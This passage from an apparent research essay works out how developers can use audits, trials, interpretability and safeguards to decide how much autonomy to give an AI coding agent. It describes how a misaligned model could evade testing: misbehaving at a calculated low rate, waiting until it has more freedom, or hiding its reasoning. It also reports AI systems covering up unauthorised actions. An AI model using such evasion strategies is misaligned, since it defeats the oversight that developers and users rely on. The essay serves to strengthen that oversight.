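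High sensitivity alone doesn't make a clean result informative. Suppose another audit flags 90 per cent of faulty agents but also 85 per cent of sound ones. A clean result would leave a 1.34 per cent chance of a fault, and at L = 100 the developer would have to refuse. Kaur makes this point about red-teaming, where evaluators often report how frequently their attacks succeed. If an attack works on almost every model, safe or unsafe, its failure is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

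Kaur's calculations also show why a good interpretability audit could be valuable. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A single clean result would be as informative as about 4,400 harmless responses for judging whether a model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If auditors could reliably detect an internal sign of a rare behaviour, they could therefore avoid a lot of behavioural testing. Kaur derived the formulas only for behavioural tests, and names interpretability findings as one of the next kinds of evidence to model.

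### How many test models it takes to measure sensitivity

Kaur uses the term "positive control" for a test model with a known fault, and reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the fault. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how much weight to give a clean result.

Suppose an audit catches the fault in all n test models. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the miss rate, which is about 3/n when n is large. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. After 30 test models without a miss, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 10 per cent.

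Higher stakes require more test models. At L = 100 the developer needs a miss rate below 44 per cent, and six test models without a miss are enough to show that. At L = 1,000 the miss rate has to be below 4.4 per cent, which takes 67 test models without a miss. At L = 10,000 it takes nearly 700.

Real audits miss faults, and a small sample is then even weaker evidence of high sensitivity. If an audit finds 14 of 20 faults, its estimated sensitivity is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent lower bound is about 49 per cent, which is below the break-even point for L = 100. If it finds 35 of 50, the estimate is the same, but the lower bound rises to about 57 per cent.

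These calculations assume that the test models are independent, but the models often aren't. Researchers typically plant the same fault in several models, and an auditor who recognises it in one will probably recognise it in the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of models in each group and ρ measures how similar their results are. AuditBench has 56 models in 14 groups of four. If ρ were 0.5, they would be about as informative as 22 independent models, and even a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of around 13 per cent instead of 5. Kaur describes the correction as a rough approximation. A developer who builds 50 test models should usually plant a different fault in each.

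### Two audits that miss the same faults

A developer who is unsure of one audit may commission a second. Suppose the second has the same error rates and also gives a clean result. If the two audits' errors are independent, this result divides the odds of a fault by three again, and the probability falls from 0.68 to 0.23 per cent. If the second audit always agrees with the first, the probability stays at 0.68 per cent. At L = 300, the two clean results would justify the permission in the first case but not in the second.

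The truth probably lies between these extremes, even if the auditors share no methods or staff. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) discusses systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams in the hope that the versions won't fail together. Experiments found that this improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. A failure by one version suggests that the input is hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed later research in *Modelling software design diversity* and still found clear evidence of some improvement.

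Faults in models can vary in the same way. Suppose half of all faulty agents have an obvious fault that each audit catches 95 per cent of the time, and half have a subtle one that each catches 45 per cent of the time. Each audit's overall sensitivity is still 70 per cent. But most of the faulty agents that pass the first audit have subtle faults, which the second audit will probably miss too. After two clean results, the probability of a fault is 0.38 per cent instead of 0.23 per cent.

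### Why very small probabilities are hard to support

At L = 1,000, the probability of a fault has to be below 0.1 per cent. If the prior is 2 per cent, a clean result would need to be about 20 times more probable from a sound agent than from a faulty one. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the audit would need a sensitivity of nearly 96 per cent. The developer could instead start with a lower prior, but would need good grounds for it.

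Littlewood and Strigini examined how anyone could justify such confidence in software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, which may be required to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. One possible justification is a good track record. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, even the 2 per cent prior in the example would require 48 sound models in a row, and a prior of 0.1 per cent would require 998. Littlewood and Strigini think the formula is probably too optimistic, since a new product is never quite like the earlier ones. An AI developer also faces the problem that nobody has confirmed the earlier models were sound.

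Finding and fixing faults one at a time also has diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures.

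Combining a good track record with successful tests gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement is not dramatic. Looking back in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), they stressed that they had never proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. They argued that doubts about whether a test is trustworthy matter more once long tests are easy to run. Similarly, an AI developer can repeat an automated audit thousands of times, but this won't help with faults that the audit cannot detect.

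When the evidence cannot show that a system meets a requirement, a less strict requirement may be acceptable. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software that would shut down the reactor in an emergency was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Regulators accepted the revised figure, and later testing supported it. Similarly, the coding agent's developer could add a second safeguard. If it reduced the loss from 1,000 to 100, the same clean audit would be enough to justify the permission.

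### Granting autonomy in stages

The developer can also grant a smaller permission first and watch what happens. Suppose L is 1,000 and a clean audit leaves a 0.68 per cent chance of a fault. The developer could let the agent spend a month merging changes into an internal tool that no customer uses. Over the month, a sound agent would produce a gain of 0.1 and a faulty one a loss of 10, so the expected value is about 0.03.

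The month also provides information. Suppose a faulty agent would show its fault during the month nine times out of ten, and a sound one would never look faulty. A month without incident then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers the odds of a fault from 1/147 to 1/1,470. The probability of a fault falls to 0.07 per cent, below the threshold, and the full permission has an expected value of about 0.32. This later gain could make the trial worth running even if the month itself made a small loss.

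This works only if faults would appear during the trial. An agent that causes trouble only when it has access to customer data would pass a trial without that access, and so would one that deliberately waits for more freedom before causing trouble. For such agents, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so a month without incidents provides almost no evidence of safety.

The length of the trial also limits what the developer can conclude from it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an assessor who starts with no relevant knowledge, a system that has run for a time *T* without failure has a probability of *T*/(*T* + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99 per cent chance of running for another 10 hours without failure, but only a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000. This favours extending the agent's unsupervised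 periods gradually. If the developer retrains the agent along the way, much of the earlier record may no longer apply, because retraining, like a repair, can introduce a new fault.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested that regulators could set less strict requirements for some systems early in their operational life. They added that this would be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that nobody should present it as a technical finding.

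### Models and developers that respond to the audit

The calculations so far use a fixed prior of 2 per cent, but expecting an audit may change how a model behaves and how much safety work a developer does. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games, in which an inspector checks whether someone is following a rule they may benefit from breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in accounting and environmental monitoring.

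In a simple version of the game, a developer who cheats by skipping safety work gains 1 if no auditor checks and loses 4 if an auditor catches it. An audit costs the auditor 1, always finds any violation, and prevents a loss of 20 when it finds one. The developer would always cheat if there were no audits and never cheat if audits were certain, but then auditing would be a waste of money. The game settles with the auditor checking 20 per cent of the time and the developer cheating 5 per cent of the time. At those rates, cheating and complying are equally attractive to the developer, an audit's expected benefit equals its cost, and neither side can do better by changing its behaviour.

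Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 means the auditor needs to check only 10 per cent of the time, but the developer still cheats 5 per cent of the time, because that figure depends only on the auditor's costs and losses. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that checks it. Less reliable audits would increase cheating, to about 7 per cent of the time if they caught only 70 per cent of violations. An auditor who could commit to a fixed rate in advance would do better. With the original penalty and perfect audits, a binding promise to check 21 per cent of the time would make cheating unprofitable.

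A misaligned model can also choose how often to misbehave. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyses an AI that wants to insert security vulnerabilities and must first pass 1,000 tests that it can't distinguish from real work. If it misbehaved on every task, the company would be certain to catch it. If it gains nothing from behaving well, its best strategy is to misbehave on about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it would insert about ten vulnerabilities over 10,000 real tasks.

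By the same formula, running 10,000 tests would not improve the chance of catching this AI. The AI would misbehave ten times less often and still pass 37 per cent of the time, but it would then insert only about one vulnerability. More testing therefore reduces L and leaves sensitivity unchanged. If the AI also valued each task it did properly, at even a thousandth of what it gained from a vulnerability, its best strategy would be never to misbehave. These results assume tests that look exactly like real work, which evaluation awareness makes hard to achieve.

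Hidden tests can also make a misaligned AI behave well. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes related research in which an AI with an imperfect memory never knows whether a task is a test. With enough tests, a misaligned AI either eventually reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection, and the designer benefits in both cases.

Publishing the details of an audit in advance can weaken it. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer that sees which harms an auditor plans to follow up and then shifts its safety work toward those harms. The measured harms may lessen while others get worse. In the coding agent's case, the developer should publish the pass mark but keep the test cases secret, and the auditor should choose some of them at random.

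### Confidence in a whole safety case

An audit usually supports only one claim among many in a safety case, and small doubts about the other claims accumulate. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how such doubts add up in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It depended on seven components, including how fast the developer would notice an attack and whether each piece of reasoning was sound.

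If the components are independent and all of them are necessary, the probability that the claim holds is the product of their probabilities. For seven components to reach 95 per cent overall, each would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent. Adding up the components' probabilities of being false gives a lower limit on the overall probability, even when the components are related, and leads to almost the same requirement. The coding agent at L = 100 needs more than 99 per cent confidence overall, or about 99.86 per cent for each of the seven components.

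Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could support figures like these, and they also point out two problems with the method. Every extra claim lowers the total, even one that only states an assumption the argument already made, so a more thorough argument can score worse. Separate arguments for the same conclusion also don't raise the total. More flexible methods take more work, and Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, note that the extra effort has discouraged practitioners from using such methods at all.

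### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody has measured how often trained models have hidden goals, so the 2 per cent prior is a guess. A sceptic could say that the precise-looking results only disguise the guesswork. Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers they respect oppose putting probabilities on design faults for similar reasons and think it invites self-delusion.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers spent three months on Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers considered giving likelihood ratios for the evidence but decided not to publish them in the main text, because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreement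 was over whether the tests measured the right thing. They used verbal grades instead. For example, they judged that the tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacked the stealth to do harm in real use.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that refusing to state probabilities doesn't remove the uncertainty. Anyone who grants a permission is acting as if the risk were below some threshold, whether or not they state it. The developer can also do much of the reasoning without a precise prior. At L = 100, a clean result justifies the permission if the prior is below 2.9 per cent, so people who put it at 0.5 and 2 per cent can agree on the decision. With this break-even analysis, they can see whether their disagreement affects the decision and which number is worth investigating.

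Disagreement about the prior sometimes affects the decision. If reasonable estimates of the prior range from 1 to 5 per cent, the probability of a fault after a clean result is between 0.34 and 1.7 per cent, a range that includes the 0.99 per cent threshold. The developer should then report that the audit has not settled the question, rather than choose a prior that gives a definite answer.

A more cautious approach is to assume the worst that the evidence allows. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues helped to develop, an expert makes one statement they can defend, and the analyst works out the least favourable beliefs consistent with it. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case, the system fails once in 100,000 demands if the expert is right and on every demand if the expert is wrong. The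 overall probability of failure on a given demand is then about 1 per cent, nearly all of it from the expert's 1 per cent of doubt. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to find the worst case across a collection of such problems.

The same reasoning applies to an audit's sensitivity. If the developer is 80 per cent confident that the sensitivity is at least 70 per cent, and knows nothing about the remaining cases, the lowest possible average sensitivity is 0.8 × 70, or 56 per cent. That is almost exactly the break-even point at L = 100, so confidence below 80 per cent would not be enough.

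Bishop and colleagues warn that this kind of conservatism can be "very unforgiving" until there is extensive evidence of operation without failure. A developer who follows a worst-case rule and can't rule out a high prior will refuse every permission, however much a sound agent would have achieved. Someone still has to judge which possibilities are too far-fetched to include.

Worst-case figures may be most useful for deciding how large a permission to grant. Suppose the developer accepts that the prior could be as high as 5 per cent and the audit's sensitivity as low as 50 per cent, with the false-alarm rate still at 10 per cent. After a clean result, the odds of a fault are at most about 1 to 34. The developer can't justify a permission with L = 100 at those odds, but could justify one that limits the loss to 30 times the benefit. For example, the developer could let the agent merge changes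 only to code that colleagues can restore before customers use it.

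## Must a model be understood before it may act alone?

Under these calculations, the developer can grant the coding agent a permission while knowing little about its internals, as long as tests, trials and safeguards make the expected loss small enough. Some researchers think this would be a mistake for very capable models, because a model that deceived its testers would make the estimates in the calculation unreliable. Others think that understanding is the wrong condition to set, either because society manages without it in comparable cases or because few people would act on what they learned.

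### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei makes the best-known case for giving interpretability a strong role. He notes that developers grow models rather than design them, so they can't predict harmful behaviour well or rule it out. He argues that talking to a model is a poor way to find out whether it is deceptive, like asking people whether they are terrorists. He thought that AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Such systems would have so much autonomy that he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

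Amodei wants a check-up, something like a brain scan, that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. This requires less than a full understanding of the model. Developers would scan a model, treat what they found and scan it again. He thought such tests would probably become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to deploy its most capable models.

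He said Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a reliable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). By his own forecast, the powerful systems might arrive several years before the scan. To close the gap, he proposed more research and controls on chip exports to China, which might give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability.

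Amodei did not want governments to require the scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. He therefore supports interpretability as a condition of deployment in the long run, but in 2025 he did not propose banning the deployment of unscanned models.

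The 2027 goal now looks out of reach if "by 2027" means the start of the year, and difficult if it means the end. In Anthropic's test of activation descriptions, published in 2026, auditors who had the descriptions but not the training data missed the planted motivation at least 85 per cent of the time. The company had also set a more modest aim, that interpretability should add meaningful signal to behavioural methods. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it retired the wider goal containing this aim. The accompanying update says interpretability evidence appears in all recent system cards, the reports published with new models, but gives no measure of how much that evidence added.

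Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, built up from interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call pragmatic interpretability in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

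Researchers are still interested in using interpretability for safety. Lindsey argues that the need has become more urgent, partly because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of models' thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But a rule that no model may act alone until someone fully understands it would now depend on a research programme that two of the leading teams no longer put first.

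### Testing the developer's understanding

Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, suggests in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) that evaluators should examine the developer as well as the model. The developer would have to show that it understands what sort of model it has produced and why training produced it. The more capable the model proved in behavioural tests, the more understanding the developer would have to show.

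Hubinger treats capabilities and alignment differently because a model can hide misalignment more easily than it can hide a capability. If a model pretends to be bad at a task, training it on that task pushes it to do better, and it would need considerable skill to resist. The blue team in the UK AI Security Institute's game exposed one of the sandbagging models in roughly this way. But a deceptive model that acts aligned already gives the answers that training rewards, so training doesn't push it to reveal its misalignment.

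Developers who prevent deception from arising may never have to detect it in a model capable of hiding it, so Hubinger concludes that prevention could be easier than detection. He worries that companies would have little reason to do this preventive work if regulators settled on a behavioural test and people came to treat passing it as proof of safety.

His standard does not specifically require interpretability. Hubinger states that he is not asking for a standard based on mechanisms, and that any good account of why training should produce a safe model ought to count. He wanted to avoid tying the standard to techniques that might soon be out of date. He set no deadline, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how to prove that they understood a model. He considered several possible tests and found a problem with each:

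- Causal scrubbing checks an explanation by replacing the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant and seeing whether the behaviour survives. An explanation that counts the whole model as relevant passes automatically, because there is nothing to replace.
- Auditing games measure how well a tool distinguishes between many models. A good score doesn't show that anyone understands the particular model they want to release.
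- Predicting a model's behaviour on new tasks is closer to what matters, but a developer could do it by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either. Nobody can test the most important predictions in advance, since a model might wait for a sign of real power that testers can't fake.

In later comments Hubinger added that the standard should cover the worst case. An explanation that holds on average over a narrow set of inputs has the same weakness as a behavioural test on those inputs. He also suggested an easier version, in which developers would have to explain after each failure exactly why it occurred. He thought this might be enough if AI progressed slowly, but it would not protect against a first failure that nobody could recover from.

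How to prove that a model is understood remains an open problem. By November 2025, Hubinger thought most current models were pretty well aligned and that people could still oversee them by reading what they did. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he expects this kind of oversight to become much harder as models improve, but sees no fundamental reason why overseeing their internals must become harder too. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned during a test but no better at keeping its awareness of the test out of its activations.

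That is a reason for hope, but it doesn't show that white-box oversight will keep up. Larger models also contain more that needs explaining. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

The two men also differ on how developers should use the tools. Hubinger wants developers to use interpretability for feedback during training, so that they can find misalignment and learn how to fix it. Amodei wants them to use it as a hidden exam for important production models, so that its results stay independent of training. Developers could satisfy both by experimenting freely on test models with planted faults and reserving some tools for the model they plan to release. Hubinger suspects that the strongest evidence for a training method will come from trying it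 beforehand on such test models. That would be evidence of understanding in his sense, even if the developer learned little about the released model's circuits.

### The case against an open-box test

Konrad and colleagues accept that knowing how a model works is useful evidence for deciding whether to deploy it, a view they call the open-box principle. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for treating that evidence as the decisive condition for deployment.

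Konrad and colleagues argue that transparency isn't necessary when someone can check the outputs independently. If a model writes a mathematical proof and a proof checker accepts it, the proof is valid however the model found it. Much of the coding agent's work is harder to verify, because a program can pass its tests and still contain a flaw. Konrad and colleagues group test suites with clinical trials and crash statistics, as checks that provide evidence but not certainty.

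Transparency also isn't sufficient, because a team could understand a model perfectly and still deploy it for the wrong task, with nobody watching for failures and no means of withdrawing it. This part of the argument is hard to dispute. The 53-point gap from the medical triage study has also been cited as evidence that understanding a model doesn't bring control over it. But a decision about permissions requires detection more than control, and the probe in that study could still have alerted a reviewer.

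Konrad and colleagues mainly compare AI models to surgeons. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how her brain produces each decision. It relies on evidence that she is competent in a defined role, and on institutions that monitor her results, hold her liable for malpractice and can withdraw her licence. Konrad and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI. They would authorise a particular use rather than a model in general, so the same model might be allowed to draft letters but not to diagnose patients without supervision.

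To record whether the arrangements are in place, they propose a standard called Verification Coverage. It has six components, and an assessor gives each a 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, or a 0 if it isn't. For a deployment *d* with component scores *v*₁(*d*) to *v*₆(*d*), the overall result is

VC(*d*) = min(*v*₁(*d*), …, *v*₆(*d*)).

A score of zero on any required component therefore blocks the deployment, however good the other scores are. If all six components score one, the deployment is eligible for approval, but the responsible institution must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An assessor may also publish a weighted average, but only alongside the six separate scores.

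Konrad and colleagues illustrate the components by rating how well existing rules in five sectors provide for them, on a scale of high, medium and low.

| Component | What has to be in place | Medicine | Credit | Employment | Autonomous systems and infrastructure | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Real use stays within the authorised task | High | High | High | Medium | Medium |
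| Verifier strength | Someone can check the outputs | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring maturity | Someone would notice failures and drift after release | Low | Low | Medium | High | Low |
| Accountability clarity | A named party is responsible | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Contestability | Affected people can get reasons and appeal | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Low |
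| Revocation readiness | Triggers and procedures for withdrawal exist in advance | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The low score for monitoring in medicine is based on a 2024 review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The documents for only 62 of them (9 per cent) included a prospective study of the device's performance after release.

Every sector has at least one low score. If an assessor counted "low" as a zero, AI would fail in all five, including medicine, the sector the proposal is modeled on. A standard stricter than current practice may be justified, but the claim that societies already know how to govern expertise they can't inspect then gives it less support.

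The yes-or-no scoring also leaves out much of what the coding agent's developer needs to know. A monitoring plan could score 1 and still miss most concealed flaws. Unlike the threshold rule, the minimum rule does not require more when the possible loss is larger, so the assessor would have to consider the stakes when judging what is "sufficient". The standard works better as a list of reasons to refuse a permission than as a way to decide how large a permission to grant.

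### How far the comparison with surgeons holds

The institutions that oversee surgeons work partly because surgeons are people. Colleagues can guess what might tempt a surgeon to hide a mistake, and most surgeons fear a lawsuit or the loss of their licence. Nobody has shown that the prospect of losing a permission deters a model in the same way. Konrad and colleagues say that their comparison concerns institutions and doesn't treat AI as a human expert. Their scheme holds the company that deploys the model responsible, and companies do respond to liability. Liability should discourage carelessness, but it can't make a company act on a fault it can't detect.

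Copying an agent also changes the risk. Suppose each of 1,000 surgeons has an independent 1 per cent chance of a dangerous habit. About ten will have it, and the other 990 can keep working when the hospitals find out. Now suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one agent that has a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault. The expected number of faulty workers is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none is faulty and a 1 per cent chance that all are. If 1,000 failures at once would do more than 1,000 times the harm of one, the company should use a larger loss in its calculation than it would for the surgeons.

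A surgeon builds a record over years, while supervisors watch and patients have time to report complications. A thousand copies of an agent can complete a thousand hours of work in one hour, but that record won't show faults that appear only after a long run. Some flaws in the code they write may also not surface for months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

Some of the differences favour AI. A developer can test the same agent on thousands of slight variations of a situation, and can withdraw every copy at once. It can also examine the agent's activations, whereas no medical board could do the equivalent with a surgeon. The history of licensing therefore shows that society can manage without looking inside an expert's head, but society might have chosen to look if it could.

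Konrad and colleagues concede that examining a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, and that such evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. So far it has rarely been both reliable and the only signal available. For example, on models trained to deny a hidden goal, comparing output probabilities worked about as well as a probe. Where no reliable check exists, under their rule the system may not act alone on consequential matters, although it may still advise a named person who decides.

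### Whether people would act on what they found

Suppose a deception probe gives high scores whenever the coding agent reviews security code, but nobody can find anything wrong with the reviews. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that this probably wouldn't persuade a company to do anything expensive, such as withdrawing the model. Even if theory and experiments very strongly supported the method, the people in charge would want to see the model do something recognisably bad.

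The argument also applies to a more advanced tool that could truthfully report what a model knows. It might indicate that a proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this was unlikely to be an accident. Redwood Research doubts that people would take strong action if they still couldn't see how the harm would happen after hearing an explanation. The evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand. Malign reasoning read from a model's internals might be enough if it also predicted what the model later did.

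This is a forecast about how people will behave, presented without experimental support. It can be consistent with the experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI more than they should, because those participants had almost nothing to lose by accepting an answer, while a company that withdraws a product loses revenue. The same managers might therefore accept a reassuring internal result too readily and demand far more evidence before acting on an alarming one. That would be the most dangerous combination for a developer that uses interpretability to decide whether a model may act alone.

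Redwood Research sees several ways internal evidence could still matter. For example, it can lead auditors to an input on which the model plainly misbehaves, which they can then show to everyone else. They would have to be open about how hard they searched, since with enough effort they might make any model look misaligned.

People can also agree on a response before they know the result. Redwood Research imagines a legally binding contract that takes effect when a detector finds misalignment. It would in effect be a bet between people who are more worried about misalignment and people who are less worried. The developer of the coding agent could more simply commit in advance to restoring human approval of every merge if the probe's scores pass a stated level. Nobody would then have to argue for restoring approval while a popular product was at stake. Konrad and colleagues ask for much the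 same under revocation readiness, which requires thresholds and a named decision-maker before deployment.

Some useful responses don't require everyone to agree. Employees who trust the probe's results could monitor the agent more closely, provided this took few resources. Many decisions about autonomy are similar. Moving the agent down one rung takes reviewers' time, but it is far less disruptive than withdrawing the model, so weaker evidence might be enough to prompt it.

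Internal evidence can also support one interpretation of behaviour people have already seen. If an agent damaged a safety experiment, its activations might help investigators decide whether it meant to. Redwood Research expects such evidence to be a minor or moderate part of the case. A reader of the essay replied that interpretability researchers could take it as a challenge to explain their findings better.

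### Where the positions conflict

Amodei and Redwood Research disagree about where convincing evidence of danger will come from. In 2025 Amodei saw no truly compelling evidence that autonomous AI was dangerous, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". He doubted that companies would slow down for weaker evidence.

Events since then fit Redwood Research's view better. Lindsey reports that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. This is evidence from behaviour, and the interpretability team has helped find out why the models did it. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. However, a model that successfully hid its behaviour would produce no incident to investigate, so these cases can't show that behaviour will always provide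 the first warning.

Suppose a capable coding agent has an excellent record and all six components in place, but nobody can explain why it behaves well. Konrad and colleagues would allow an institution to consider it for more autonomy. Hubinger would not accept the record as sufficient, because a deceptive agent could have produced the same one. They disagree less about an agent that merges changes to code that colleagues can easily restore, since reviewers have a good chance of catching a bad change before it does much harm. The disagreement is serious for an agent that works for days with its own credentials, because the outside checks might not catch an agent that was trying to evade them.

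In other respects, the three address different questions. Hubinger asks what is true of the model and how its developer could know. Konrad and colleagues ask which institutions must exist before anyone relies on the model, and Redwood Research asks what would persuade the people who control it to act. A developer could satisfy any one of them and fail the others. It might understand its agent well but have no procedure for withdrawing it, or have a procedure but never use it because the only warning came from a probe and didn't persuade the people in charge.

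If developers had to fully understand a model before letting it act alone, no highly capable model could work unattended for days today, because nobody knows how to demonstrate full understanding. Neither Amodei nor Hubinger proposed such a ban. Hubinger's easier version, explaining past failures, is closer to what interpretability teams now do. Before giving the coding agent its own credentials, the developer could require a tested explanation of every serious failure so far. The developer would still have to limit the damage from kinds of failure the agent hadn't yet shown.

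## Which permissions and monitoring duties could a finding change?

The developer can limit the damage from unknown failures by restricting what the coding agent may do and by monitoring it closely. Several published schemes sort these choices into grades. An audit finding could in principle move an agent from one grade to another, but the schemes mostly don't specify which findings should do so.

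### Published schemes for grading autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the work and can take over at any time. At level 3 the agent leads the work and consults the user about preferences. At level 4 it asks only for approval of specified risky steps, and at level 5 the user can only observe.

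They also propose autonomy certificates, which an independent body would issue to tell other developers and agents how a given agent behaves. They suggest measuring autonomy separately from capability, using tests in which a user works with the agent on a task, so a certificate would rest on behavioural evidence. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents into risk tiers, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

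*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's autonomy level from its permission to take part in a particular action. At A0 the agent only observes, at A1 it makes proposals, at A2 it acts after a person approves, at A3 it acts on its own within set bounds, and at A4 it can delegate authority to other agents. The coding agent would be at A1 on rung 1 and at A2 on rung 2. Rungs 3 and 4 would both count as A3, but far more can go wrong on rung 4, so the developer would have to use the bounds to distinguish them.

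*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, recommends that organisations examine where they deploy a system, which affordances it has there, and which permissions they give it, rather than use a ladder. They should decide whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure or AI research, and consider every action that a tool would make possible. They should also prepare for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. Stix and colleagues chose these external factors because researchers still understand too little about models' capabilities and tendencies. Interpretability findings are mostly about tendencies, so the scheme does not cover them.

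The most detailed link between autonomy and evidence comes from Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run computer networks and cloud services. They describe each rung *k* as

*A*ₖ = (tools that read, tools that write, gates),

where a gate is a check that the agent cannot bypass. An "operational assurance contract" then sets out what each rung requires, including the evidence the agent must supply, its budget, and the arrangements for undoing a change. For example, an agent might respond to a slow web service by looking up recent changes, searching the logs and proposing to reverse one of them. The reversal would have to pass policy checks and a small trial before it reached every user. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for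 agents that change a system's configuration.

All of these schemes base the level on the user's role or the agent's behaviour, tools or surroundings, and none explicitly uses evidence from the model's internals. The contract has an obvious place for such evidence, since a developer could add an audit result to what a rung requires.

### An illustrative mapping for the coding agent

The following mapping is an illustration based on these schemes and the earlier evidence on audits. No organisation has adopted it. Suppose the agent already merges its own changes to internal tools (rung 3) but still needs approval for code that customers use (rung 2). The developer would like to move some of the customer code to rung 3.

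| Finding | Permission | Monitoring | Further testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault confirmed by intervention | Require approval before every merge, and suspend the affected tasks | Watch for the confirmed mechanism, and recheck changes already merged | Search for inputs that make the fault visible, then audit any repair with an unused detector |
| Suspicious feature, not confirmed | Keep the present permissions, but postpone the extension | Review a larger sample of merges for a fixed period | Intervene on the feature, with random features as a control |
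| Clean result, validated audit | Extend rung 3 to customer code that colleagues can restore, if the probability of a fault is below the threshold | Keep the present level | Test kinds of fault that the validation left out |
| Clean result, unvalidated audit | No change | No reduction | Plant faults in copies of the agent and measure the audit's error rates |

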